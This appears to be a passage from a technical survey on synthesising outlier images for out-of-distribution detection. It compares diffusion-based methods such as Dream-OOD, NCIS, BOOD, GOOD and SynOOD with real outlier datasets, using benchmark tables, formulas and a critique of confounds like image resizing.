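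Most of the average gain in near OOD detection on CIFAR-100 comes from one method, which rose from 63.7% to 72.0%, while eight of the 18 methods got worse. Combining synthetic ID images with real outliers also gave mixed results. With outlier exposure, near OOD detection rose from 88.6% to 90.2% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 78.0% to 77.4% on CIFAR-100.

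## Diffusion models steered by a classifier

Diffusion models can produce far more realistic outliers than FIG's search, and several methods steer them with signals from a classifier. Training on these outliers usually improves detection, but the published gains also depend on how researchers resized the images and which detector score they used. The generators were trained on billions of web images, so their outliers draw on real outside data even in methods described as needing none.

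### How to steer a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes each image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

and a network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so the last mixtures are nearly pure noise. Removing the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ gives an estimate of the clean image:

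$$x_{0|t}=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

If a pixel value of 0.5 receives noise of 1.0 when $\bar\alpha_t=0.36$, the noisy value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.1. A network that predicts noise of 0.9 would then estimate the clean value as (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.9)/0.6, or about 0.63. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise, estimates the clean image, mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before, and repeats until no noise remains.

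One way to steer this process is to change the conditioning vector, an extra input to the network that usually encodes a text prompt. Another is to score the clean estimate at every step, for example with a classifier, and shift the image along the gradient of that score. Dream-OOD, NCIS and BOOD change the conditioning vector of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, while GOOD shifts the image along gradients.

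### Dream-OOD: outliers that no prompt describes

A prompt can name a known class, but it is hard to write one for a picture just outside that class. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, therefore look for outliers among the conditioning vectors themselves. Their method, Dream-OOD, has five steps:

1. Encode each class name with Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which stays fixed.
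2. Train an image network so that the features of each training image point in the same direction as the vector for its class name.
3. Sample outliers among these features as NPOS does, by adding Gaussian noise to the most isolated ones.
4. Put the resulting vector into the prompt in place of the class name, and generate an image.
5. Train a classifier to separate these images from real ones by their energy, with the loss from VOS.

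The amount of noise in step 3 controls how far the images are from the known classes. A variance of 0.03 worked well, but 0.2 gave images that were too far away to help.

Du and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, Dream-OOD missed 38.8% of outliers, while the energy detector without outlier training missed 48.7%. NPOS missed 44.0%, so turning the sampled points into pictures seems to have helped.

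It was also slow. Generating 100,000 images took 10.1 hours, training the image network took 8.2 and training the final classifier took 8.5, while VOS took 8.2 hours altogether. At the speed Zhao and colleagues reported for 224×224 images, FIG could generate 100,000 outliers in under eight minutes, although the hardware may have differed.

### NCIS and the effect of resizing

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that Dream-OOD relies on a separate image network. Stable Diffusion could draw something else from a vector that this network places inside a class, or draw the class from a vector placed outside it. Their method, NCIS, uses Stable Diffusion itself to find the vectors. For each training image, it starts from the vector for the class name and takes three gradient steps that reduce the model's error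 in predicting noise added to that image. The adjusted vector makes Stable Diffusion more likely to produce the image.

NCIS also changes how to sample around these vectors. The vectors of a class may lie along a curved surface, which a Gaussian describes badly, so a second network learns an invertible map that flattens the surface. Suppose the vectors of a class have two coordinates and lie on the curve $v_2=v_1^2$. The map

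$$(v_1,v_2)\mapsto(v_1,\;v_2-v_1^2)$$

moves them all onto a straight line. NCIS fits a Gaussian to the flattened data, draws an unlikely point such as (1, 0.3), and maps it back to (1, 1.3), just off the curve. A Gaussian fitted directly to the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) would be densest at (0, 0.67), which isn't on the curve at all. The map must preserve volume, or the network could satisfy its training objective by shrinking all the data to a point.

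NCIS missed 33.9% of outliers on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-100 it missed 10.8%, compared with 40.3% for Dream-OOD, but much of that difference comes from how the images were resized rather than from the content of the outliers. Stable Diffusion's images have to be shrunk to CIFAR's 32×32 pixels. Doorenbos and colleagues changed the resizing method and the parts of NCIS one at a time, training on 6,400 outliers.

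| Resizing of outliers | Sampling | Conditioning vectors | Outliers missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | NPOS | Dream-OOD | 48.8 |
| Bilinear | NPOS | Dream-OOD | 33.5 |
| Bilinear | Gaussian | Dream-OOD | 29.5 |
| Bilinear | Gaussian | NCIS | 20.2 |
| Bilinear | Flattening network | NCIS | 18.6 |
| Random choice of the two | Flattening network | NCIS | 12.8 |

The two changes in resizing account for 21.1 of the 36.0 points gained, the new vectors for 9.3, and the flattening network for 1.6. Detection seemed to suffer when the training outliers and the test images were resized by different methods. Doorenbos and colleagues infer that detectors respond more to fine pixel statistics than to what an image shows, which fits the earlier evidence about speckle in the LSUN test images. NCIS still clearly beats Dream-OOD when both use bilinear resizing.

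Finding the vectors for CIFAR-100 took about 13 hours on eight A100 GPUs, although using only a fraction of the training images gave nearly as good results.

### BOOD: crossing from one class to another

*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps Dream-OOD's image network but finds outliers with an adversarial attack. It moves each training image's features in small steps that make the correct class less likely, using only the sign of the gradient, as FIG does. It counts the steps until the predicted class changes and selects the images that need the fewest. It then moves those images' features across the class boundary and a few steps beyond, and Stable Diffusion generates pictures from the resulting features.

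BOOD missed 35.4% of outliers on ImageNet-100 and 10.7% on CIFAR-100. As with NCIS, the improvement over Dream-OOD is very large on CIFAR-100's small images and modest on ImageNet-100's larger ones, so differences in resizing may have contributed. BOOD also takes less time to prepare: *GOOD* reports less than an hour for the features and 7.5 hours for the images.

However, the boundary that BOOD crosses separates two known classes, so crossing it does not by itself make an image OOD. If the features of a hamster move far enough to count as a mouse, Stable Diffusion might draw a mouse, which is another class in CIFAR-100. Du and colleagues found that blending the vectors of two classes tends to give ordinary pictures of known classes. BOOD's results suggest that it doesn't generate such pictures often enough to ruin the training.

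### GOOD: guidance at every denoising step

GOOD guides the pixels with an ordinary trained classifier instead of a separate image network. Of the diffusion methods, it is the closest to FIG, since both follow gradients of an energy computed from the classifier's logits. Its score can be either the energy from JEM or the nearest-neighbour distance from NPOS, measured from the image's features to the training features.

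GOOD raises the chosen score. For the cat-dog-truck classifier, an image with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has an energy of −4.07, and one with logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 has an energy of −1.68, so the guidance pushes images towards the higher value. FIG lowers its own energy function to produce images that the classifier labels confidently. GOOD instead starts near a known class and moves away from it, so its outliers need not be confident mistakes.

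Generation starts from noise and a prompt such as "A high-quality image of the hen". Each denoising step goes like this:

1. Predict the noise and estimate the clean image $x_{0|t}$.
2. Compute the chosen score $S$ on that estimate, averaged over small random disturbances to make its gradient smoother.
3. Take the gradient of $S$ with respect to the noisy image $x_t$. This involves working back through the classifier and the diffusion model.
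4. Take the gradient of $S$ with respect to the clean estimate, which involves only the classifier.
5. Make the ordinary denoising step and add both gradients.

In symbols, the new image is

$$x_{t-1}=\operatorname{step}(x_t,x_{0|t})+\frac{\rho_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\nabla_{x_t}S(x_{0|t})+\mu_t\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\nabla_{x_{0|t}}S(x_{0|t}),$$

where $\alpha_t=\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, and $\rho_t$ and $\mu_t$ set the strength of the two gradients. Whichever score GOOD uses, it enters in both places at every step. The guidance grows stronger as the noise disappears and the picture takes shape.

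Weak guidance can produce an ordinary picture of a hen, while strong guidance produces images that are too easy to tell apart from real ones. *GOOD* therefore mixes images made at many strengths rather than seeking a single best one. It uses 12,500 images guided by the energy, at 25 combinations of strengths, and 10,500 guided by the feature distance, at seven strengths. At high strengths, energy guidance makes whole scenes abstract, with surreal colours and materials. Feature-distance guidance keeps pictures realistic but adds odd details, such as strange fur on a cat.

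Under OpenOOD's definition, a change of appearance does not make a known class OOD. A cat with strange fur is still a cat, so some of these images are arguably mislabelled. GOOD counts such changes as outliers by design. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell only slightly, from 87.6% to 87.2%, but the classifier would need to be tested on cartoons or unusual animals to show whether it now rejects them.

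Each guided 512×512 image takes about 5.7 times as long to generate as an unguided one. Generating the 23,000 images therefore takes about as long as generating 131,000 unguided ones, which is roughly comparable to Dream-OOD's 100,000, and there is no image network to train.

### How much of GOOD's gain comes from its outliers

At test time, GOOD combines the feature distance $D$ with the energy $\hat E$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

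$$G(x)=w\,D(x)+(1-w)\,\hat E(x),\qquad w=1-e^{-a\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{test}}\|q_{\text{ID}})}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the feature distances of the whole test set with those of held-out ID images. With $a=1$, a divergence of 0.5 gives the feature distance a weight of 39%, and a divergence of 3 gives it 95%. This suits the benchmark, where feature distance separates textures best and energy works better on plants and scenes. But a system that judges inputs one at a time has no test set to measure, and it would receive a changing mixture of ID and OOD inputs.

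The table compares the diffusion methods, with figures in per cent.

| Method | ImageNet-100, outliers missed | ImageNet-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, outliers missed | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy detector, no outliers | 48.7 | 89.5 | 80.2 | 77.1 |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8 | 92.0 | 40.3 | 90.2 |
| NCIS | 33.9 | 93.3 | 10.8 | 97.5 |
| BOOD | 35.4 | 92.4 | 10.7 | 97.4 |
| GOOD | 17.7 | 96.3 | 19.5 | 94.7 |

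GOOD's ablation shows that its large lead on ImageNet-100 comes partly from its combined score. With the energy alone as the detector, training on GOOD's outliers reduced the share missed from 48.7% to 30.8%, and AUROC was 92.8%, slightly below that of NCIS. Using the combined score reduced the share missed further, to 17.7%. Using both kinds of outliers helps only a little, since outliers from energy guidance alone gave 32.2% and those from distance guidance alone gave 32.9%, compared with 30.8% for both.

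Changing the score can greatly improve detection without any training outliers. On an ordinary classifier, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 12.9% of the textures, while the energy detector missed 63.8%. Picking the better of these two detectors for each of the four test sets would lower the average miss rate from 48.7% to 35.0%. No deployed system could make that choice, but the calculation shows how much GOOD's combined score can benefit from adapting to each test set.

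On CIFAR-100, NCIS and BOOD report better results than GOOD, which doesn't include them in its own comparison. The figures are hard to compare because the classifier trained without outliers missed 80.2% in Du and colleagues' experiments but 48.3% in those of *GOOD*, on nearly the same test sets. GOOD also worked better with a smaller generator that produces 128×128 images than with the 512×512 one, which gave 25.7%. The smaller images lose less when shrunk, which again suggests that image processing matters a great deal at this resolution.

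### Rewriting real photographs

Another way to keep outliers close to the known classes is to start from a real photograph and replace its subject. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SynOOD. A language model that can read images lists what else is in the picture. For a photograph of a panda, the list might be bamboo, a tourist and a railing. The list becomes the prompt for a version of Stable Diffusion that redraws parts of existing images. A ResNet50 classifier computes the energy of the result, and the gradient of that energy is used to adjust the starting noise. Three rounds of adjustment are enough, and the program saves computation by skipping the part of the gradient that runs through the diffusion model.

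The printed loss is a constant minus the log-sum of the logits, so lowering it lowers the energy and makes the image more typical of the known classes. The stated aim requires raising the energy, so the formula may be a misprint. If the code follows the printed formula, SynOOD steers generation toward images without a panda that the classifier still scores as typical, which would make it more like FIG than GOOD.

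SynOOD uses the images to fine-tune parts of CLIP, which then compares each input with the known class names and a large set of other words. On the full thousand-class ImageNet, SynOOD missed 14.3% of outliers, while NegLabel, the same kind of detector without the generated images, missed 25.4%. The gain was smaller on the near-OOD sets of the OpenOOD benchmark, where AUROC rose from 75.5% to 77.6%. Several methods that train on all of ImageNet do better there, the best reaching 82.2%. The near-OOD results are a little disappointing because SynOOD was designed to produce outliers near the boundary.

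A self-driving car must also locate unfamiliar objects in the scene. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street. They used Stable Diffusion, without a classifier to steer it, to paint these objects into driving photographs, either on the open road or in place of cars and other known objects. Their method, SynOE-OD, then trains an object detector with one extra class for everything unfamiliar.

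Ilyas and colleagues report average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects, places its boxes accurately and raises few false alarms. On three sets of real street scenes, their best results were 57.6%, 29.4% and 39.2%, while the strongest earlier method reached 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7%. A detector trained on the same driving photographs, but with outliers made by VOS, found 16 of 557 road obstacles. SynOE-OD found 474, with 471 false alarms. VOS trains a detector to label the boxes it proposes, but not to propose boxes around things it would otherwise treat as background.

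In 1,307 cases, Stable Diffusion replaced a car with another car, contrary to its prompt. Grounding DINO, a pretrained model that finds objects named in a text prompt, detected these cases. Restoring the original cars and their labels raised average precision on cars, a known class, from 51.0% to 54.7%. This is the contamination problem that ATOL addresses.

### Outliers from the training images alone

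Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, makes image outliers without a generator. The method, ASCOOD, computes the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to every pixel of a training photograph and adds a large multiple of it to the photograph:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\nabla_x f_y(x).$$

The pixels that most affect the classifier's output change the most. Suppose the "bird" logit has a gradient of 3 at a pixel on the bird and 0.1 at a pixel in the background. With $\alpha=0.2$, the bird pixel changes by 0.6 and the background pixel by 0.02. If the network were linear over this distance, the two changes would raise the "bird" logit by 0.2 × (3² + 0.1²), or about 1.8. The bird ends up distorted and the background nearly intact, yet the classifier may assign "bird" an even higher probability than before.

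ASCOOD is therefore closer to FIG than the diffusion methods are. Both use the classifier's gradients to create images that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, but FIG starts from noise and ASCOOD from a real scene. Keeping the scene is useful when the background correlates with the class. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. An ordinary confidence-based detector missed 60.4% of the OOD images with these familiar backgrounds, compared with 50.9% of more conventional OOD images.

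ASCOOD penalises confidence on the spoiled images. It also rescales each image's features to a fixed spread, which limits how large the logits can grow. Regmi writes the loss as an entropy penalty like FIG's but gives the derivative for the uniform target. The difference matters because the entropy penalty does little to reduce very confident predictions, which ASCOOD is designed to create. Early in training, the gradients may also fail to spoil the right pixels, so some outliers could still show a recognisable bird.

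A later version, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2026), stresses that the method needs no external data. It reports good results against more than 30 methods on seven datasets, including tests with misleading backgrounds and with closely related classes. Making each outlier takes only one gradient through the classifier, so it should take very little compute compared with hours of diffusion sampling.

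### The outside data inside the generator

Du and colleagues describe Dream-OOD as needing only the ID data and the class names, but its generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on 5 billion image-caption pairs from the web. These probably include many pictures of plants, buildings and landscapes, which are also the subjects of the OOD test images. Researchers who train on real outliers are expected to remove the test categories from them. Doing the same for a pretrained generator would mean filtering its training data and retraining it.

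One way to estimate what the generator contributes is to use it without any information about where the known classes end. Du and colleagues generated pictures from the names of 900 other ImageNet classes and compared them with pictures generated by altering the vectors of known classes in several ways, using the same number of images for each method.

| Source of outliers | ImageNet-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, outliers missed |
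|---|---|---|---|
| None (energy detector) | 89.5 | 77.1 | 80.2 |
| Names of other classes | 87.8 | 85.9 | 49.9 |
| Blended vectors of two classes | 90.8 | 87.1 | 43.4 |
| Class vectors with Gaussian noise | 89.9 | 88.8 | 45.3 |
| Dream-OOD | 92.0 | 90.2 | 40.3 |

On CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD reduced the share of missed outliers by 39.9 points, and prompting the generator with the names of other classes reduced it by 30.3. The generator and the outlier loss were evidently enough for most of the gain. On ImageNet-100, prompting with class names made detection worse than using no outliers, so the choice of vectors was essential there. Dream-OOD chooses them with a network trained on the known classes, so the classifier makes a real contribution.

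Steering also did better in SynOOD's ablation. Pictures generated from prompts alone reduced the share of missed outliers from 25.4% to 21.9%, while steered pictures reduced it to 14.3%. But the steered pictures also started from real ImageNet photographs, which could explain part of their advantage. GOOD's ablation compares training on guided images with training on no outliers, so it does not separate the effect of guidance from the effect of training on any Stable Diffusion pictures. A useful control would be to train on the same number of unguided pictures, resized in the same way, and test with the same score.

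A small experiment in *GOOD* shows how a generator can bring in outside data. A diffusion model was trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, while a classifier was trained on only five. Using the classifier to guide generation away from its five classes moved the images towards the other five. The diffusion model could generate animals and vehicles from those classes because its training data included them.

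The generator can also limit the kinds of outliers produced. On ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD missed 54.0% of textures, while NPOS, which uses no image generator, missed 9.0%. *GOOD* attributes the difficulty with textures to Stable Diffusion's training data. Doorenbos and colleagues expect similar trouble with medical images and suggest using diffusion models trained for that field. Such a model would need its own large collection of images, whereas FIG and ASCOOD can make outliers from the classifier and training data already available.

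## Generated outliers compared with real outlier datasets

Large, varied collections of real photographs have usually made better training outliers than a GAN's images. Narrow collections can be worse than a GAN's images, because a classifier trained with house numbers as outliers learns to detect little else. Even varied photographs sometimes add almost nothing when the unfamiliar images closely resemble the known classes. The creators of the most successful collection have withdrawn it.

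### GAN images against web photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used the published code for the joint confidence loss, which trains a GAN alongside the classifier, and compared the resulting classifier with an ordinary one of the same architecture. They then fine-tuned the GAN-trained classifier on photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. The table gives percentages averaged over all their OOD test sets. FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD.

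| Training data | Measure | Ordinary | GAN outliers | GAN outliers, then real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |

The GAN raised AUROC by about two points, and the real photographs added about eight more. But on CIFAR-10, the GAN also raised FPR95, the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. The two measures can disagree because FPR95 depends on the few outliers that receive the most confident predictions.

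Hendrycks and colleagues kept the code's default settings and tested one network on every OOD dataset, which is closer to real use than Lee and colleagues' separate tuning for each dataset. The defaults may still have put the GAN at a slight disadvantage, because Hendrycks and colleagues used validation outliers, such as noise and scrambled training images, to help choose the weight of their own outlier penalty.

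The last column gives results for real outliers added after GAN training, not for real outliers alone. Real outliers evidently also help without a GAN, since they raised AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100 in a separate experiment with a narrower network and no GAN. It is unclear whether GAN training helped or hurt the later fine-tuning, because the ordinary classifiers in the two experiments also differ.

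The test used only one generator, an early GAN. Hendrycks and colleagues left out larger photographs and text because GANs of that kind could not generate them reliably. The result is therefore weak evidence about diffusion models.

### Near and far outliers

Results differ greatly between test sets, which the averages don't show. These are AUROC figures, in per cent, for some of the classifiers that Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned on real outliers without a GAN. Places365 is a collection of scenes in 365 categories.

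| Training data | OOD test images | Ordinary | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.8 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.4 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 63.0 | 86.5 |
| Places365 | 69 other scene categories | 61.5 | 63.1 |

Real outliers improved far OOD detection in every case in the table. On near OOD inputs, the CIFAR-10 classifier improved by more than five points, while the CIFAR-100 and scene classifiers barely changed. A scene classifier that has learned to give uncertain predictions for objects evidently still assigns unfamiliar scenes to familiar categories.

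Training on real photographs can also leave a classifier poor at detecting inputs that look nothing like photographs. After training on outliers from ImageNet, a Tiny ImageNet classifier had an AUROC of 99.8% on house numbers but only 76.5% on Gaussian noise, which is trivial to generate. This was partly because the detector used the classifier's confidence as its score. Replacing confidence with the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution, which uses all 200 class probabilities, raised the AUROC on noise to 97.1%.

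### What makes a set of real outliers useful

The variety of outliers seems to matter more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, this time with outliers as the positive class. The test sets had one outlier for every five ID images, so random guessing would score about 17%. Ten outlier classes gave 78.5%, thirty gave 85.1% and fifty gave 85.3%, and further classes barely helped. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 were almost useless as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million photographs hardly reduced detection.

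More realistic outliers also helped. When the outliers were training images with added Gaussian noise, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern, so it did not learn to recognise new kinds of outlier.

Training outliers need not resemble the outliers the classifier meets later. For example, an SVHN classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis. But it can help if the training outliers resemble the ID data. Editing text outliers to look more like the training text improved detection significantly, presumably by removing cues such as formatting. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave hard outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest test images but got slightly worse on noise.

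In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers from SVHN as outliers lowered its detection rate on TinyImageNet from 13.6% to 9.9%, and also lowered its rate on LSUN's scenes. The joint confidence loss, which uses outliers generated by a GAN, greatly raised both rates, so generated outliers clearly beat real ones there. Real outliers did help when the datasets were swapped. With CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, an SVHN classifier detected every LSUN and TinyImageNet image, up from slightly under half. CIFAR-10's ten kinds of animal and vehicle are apparently varied enough for a classifier to learn that most photographs do not show digits, while house numbers vary too little for it to learn much about the limits of classes such as "dog" or "truck".

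Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) later compared outlier sets in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers using house numbers, 80 Million Tiny Images or OpenImages (another large collection of photographs) as outliers. The OpenImages experiments have their own baseline because they also used stronger random alterations of the training images. The table below gives AUROC in per cent. It corrects an error in the paper, which prints the ordinary classifier's results for the house-number experiment in the wrong columns.

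| OOD test images | No outliers | House numbers | 80 Million Tiny Images | No outliers, stronger alterations | OpenImages, stronger alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 94.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| LSUN classrooms | 91.6 | 91.7 | 99.5 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Faces | 79.4 | 83.6 | 99.7 | 85.7 | 99.9 |
| Smooth noise | 78.3 | 91.2 | 99.6 | 92.8 | 100.0 |

Training with either large collection nearly solves the far OOD tests. On CIFAR-100, however, 80 Million Tiny Images adds 7.0 points, while OpenImages adds only 0.4. The share of CIFAR-100 images missed falls from 62.9% to 26.1% with 80 Million Tiny Images and from 60.4% to 54.1% with OpenImages.

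A likely reason, which Bitterwolf and colleagues point out, is that the images in both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images. Its photographs have therefore gone through the same processing as the CIFAR images, so a classifier has to use their content to tell them apart. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images themselves, but the collection probably still contains many other pictures of CIFAR-100's classes, such as pickup trucks. Some of the success on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from having seen the test categories during training.

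### What the outliers teach, in theory

Bitterwolf and colleagues also worked out what a perfect classifier would learn from outlier exposure. Suppose that inputs have density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ under the ID data and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ under the training outliers, and that $\lambda$ is the weight of the outlier penalty. Define

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

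This is the probability that $x$ is ID when training outliers are $\lambda$ times as common as ID inputs. If $p(k\mid x,\text{in})$ is the true probability of class $k$ for an ID input, the classifier that minimises the loss predicts

$$q^*(k\mid x)=s(x)\,p(k\mid x,\text{in})+\frac{1-s(x)}{K}.$$

The proof relies on the classification loss and the outlier penalty both being cross-entropies at any given input. Their weighted sum is then a cross-entropy whose target is a blend of the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution, and cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction matches the target.

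Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and an image's true class probabilities give cat 93.6%. If such images are four times as common among the ID data as among the weighted outliers, $s=0.8$ and the best confidence is 0.8 × 0.936 + 0.2/3, or 81.5%. If they are four times as common among the outliers, $s=0.2$ and the best confidence is 45.4%. The earlier calculation about generated dogs is the special case in which the class is certain.

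The formula depends only on the outliers used in training, not on those the classifier meets in use, which helps explain why variety in the training outliers matters so much. If the outlier set contains pickup trucks, $s$ is low for them and the classifier learns to give them low confidence. If it contains only house numbers, pickup trucks have almost no density under the outliers, so training doesn't push the classifier to lower its confidence on them.

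The theorem describes a perfect classifier trained on unlimited data, and $s$ is undefined where both densities are zero. These limits matter particularly for artificial images. With FIG's static as the outliers, both densities are zero at nearly every photograph of an unfamiliar object. Any benefit on those photographs must come from how the network extrapolates, which the theorem doesn't cover. FIG also uses a different penalty and keeps changing its outliers, so the formula applies to it only loosely.

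This extrapolation can be unreliable. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to distinguish unlabelled CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise. It separated them perfectly, but its AUROC was 47.3% on CIFAR-100 and 34.7% on LSUN classrooms, both below the 50% expected from guessing. In theory, this detector ranks images exactly as a perfect model of the CIFAR-10 density would, so these results are further reason to doubt density as an OOD score.

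Other outlier losses lead to closely related detectors. For the energy loss of Liu and colleagues, the best possible energy depends on $s$ alone, so the detector is equivalent to a network trained to separate ID data from the training outliers. Confidence after outlier exposure also reflects how clearly an image belongs to one class, which helps when the training outliers are poor. With house numbers as outliers, the output of such a network averaged an AUROC of 58.5% over the other test sets, and combining it with the classifier's confidence raised the average to 90.2%.

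When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the methods in the same way, those that used outliers performed about equally well. Averaged over five combinations of training data and outliers, outlier exposure missed 19.5% of the test outliers and a classifier with an added "reject" class missed 19.3%, compared with 60.8% for ordinary classifiers. Choosing a better set of outliers would probably help more than choosing a different loss. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the reject class less competitive, but with good outliers it seems to work about as well as the uniform target used in outlier exposure.

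### Using real and generated outliers together

Kong and Ramanan, in *OpenGAN*, combine the two sources. Their detector is the discriminator of a GAN, and it usually works on features from a classifier that has already finished training. It learns to separate ID features from real outliers and from the generator's imitations:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real outliers}}\big[\log(1-D(x'))\big]+\lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big].$$

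Setting $\lambda_G$ to zero leaves a detector trained only on real outliers, while $\lambda_o = 0$ gives an ordinary GAN, whose discriminator earlier researchers had found to be a poor detector. Kong and Ramanan traced the problem to the choice of checkpoint. As the generator's samples become more like the ID data, the discriminator loses its ability to discriminate, so neither the last checkpoint nor the one with the lowest training error works well. They instead keep the checkpoint that best separates ID data from a validation set of real outliers, so even the version that never trains on real outliers uses some for model selection.

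One experiment used Tiny ImageNet as the ID data and, in turn, CIFAR-10, SVHN, handwritten digits and street scenes as the real outliers. The detector was tested on all four. The first results column below averages the twelve pairs in which the training or validation outliers came from a different dataset than the test outliers. The second column is for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Its outliers are pixels of objects outside the network's classes, such as strollers. All figures are AUROC in per cent.

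| Detector's training outliers | Tiny ImageNet, unfamiliar datasets | Street scenes, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 89.3 | 86.1 |
| Generated only, checkpoint chosen with real ones | 98.0 | 70.9 |
| Both | 98.0 | 88.5 |

On Tiny ImageNet, training on generated features worked clearly better than training on real outliers, and adding the real outliers did not help further. However, each real outlier set was narrow, as in the experiments with house numbers. A collection as varied as 80 Million Tiny Images would be harder to beat. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the detectors trained on real outliers used their last checkpoint.

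On the street scenes, by contrast, the real outliers beat the generated ones by 15 points. These real outliers came from the same kind of photograph as the test outliers. The generated-only detector did slightly worse than the network's ordinary confidence, which scored 72.1%. Kong and Ramanan found that the real-only detector did worse than the generated-only one when trained on outlier pixels from only about ten photographs, but better with about fifty. Generated outliers seem most useful when the real ones are few or unrepresentative.

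### Newer comparisons

Few papers on newer generators include a classifier trained on real outliers; the FIG and Dream-OOD experiments, for example, do not. The main comparison by Zheng and colleagues covers only methods that generate outliers. Their claim that ATOL is competitive with real outliers can still be roughly checked, because its CIFAR classifiers have the same architecture as those of Bitterwolf and colleagues. With CIFAR-10 as training data, ATOL's 91.2% on CIFAR-100 falls between the 90.0% for OpenImages and the 94.8% for 80 Million Tiny Images. The detectors and training procedures differ, so these results support the claim but don't show whether generated or real outliers are better.

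The SIO experiments allow a closer comparison because they tested both kinds of outlier with the same networks and test sets. On near OOD images, outlier exposure with real photographs scored 1.2 AUROC points higher than VOS's generated features for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, it scored 2.1 points lower than VOS and also did worse than the energy detector without outliers.

The choice of real outliers affects these benchmark scores as well. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with TIN-597, the outlier set from OpenOOD v1.5. Detection improved on most of the benchmark's test sets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. "TIN" stands for Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the near OOD tests for CIFAR-10. An outlier set prepared in a similar way could help on that test because the images were processed alike, as well as because of their content. OpenOOD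 reports near and far results separately, but this does not entirely remove the problem.

Real outliers are easy to obtain for text. Hendrycks and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia and raised the average AUROC from 82.7% to 97.7% for a classifier of newsgroup posts and from 82.1% to 99.3% for a classifier of questions. Most of their test outliers were other kinds of writing, such as reviews, emails and translated news, which differ in style as well as subject. A toxicity detector faces a harder problem if the unfamiliar comments read much like the familiar ones, and Wikipedia sentences would help little with it.

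*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas et al., 2025) uses a language model to write outliers in the required style. This removes the need to collect a separate outlier dataset, but a language model, like Stable Diffusion, has already learned from a vast amount of outside data. A fair comparison would therefore test the generated outliers against real text of the same style and subject, not just encyclopedia sentences.

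### Access and overlap

80 Million Tiny Images was the standard outlier set for small images until its creators withdrew it, after Birhane and Prabhu pointed out offensive images in it. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend OpenImages as a replacement, but it was clearly less useful on CIFAR-100, and they were still looking for something better.

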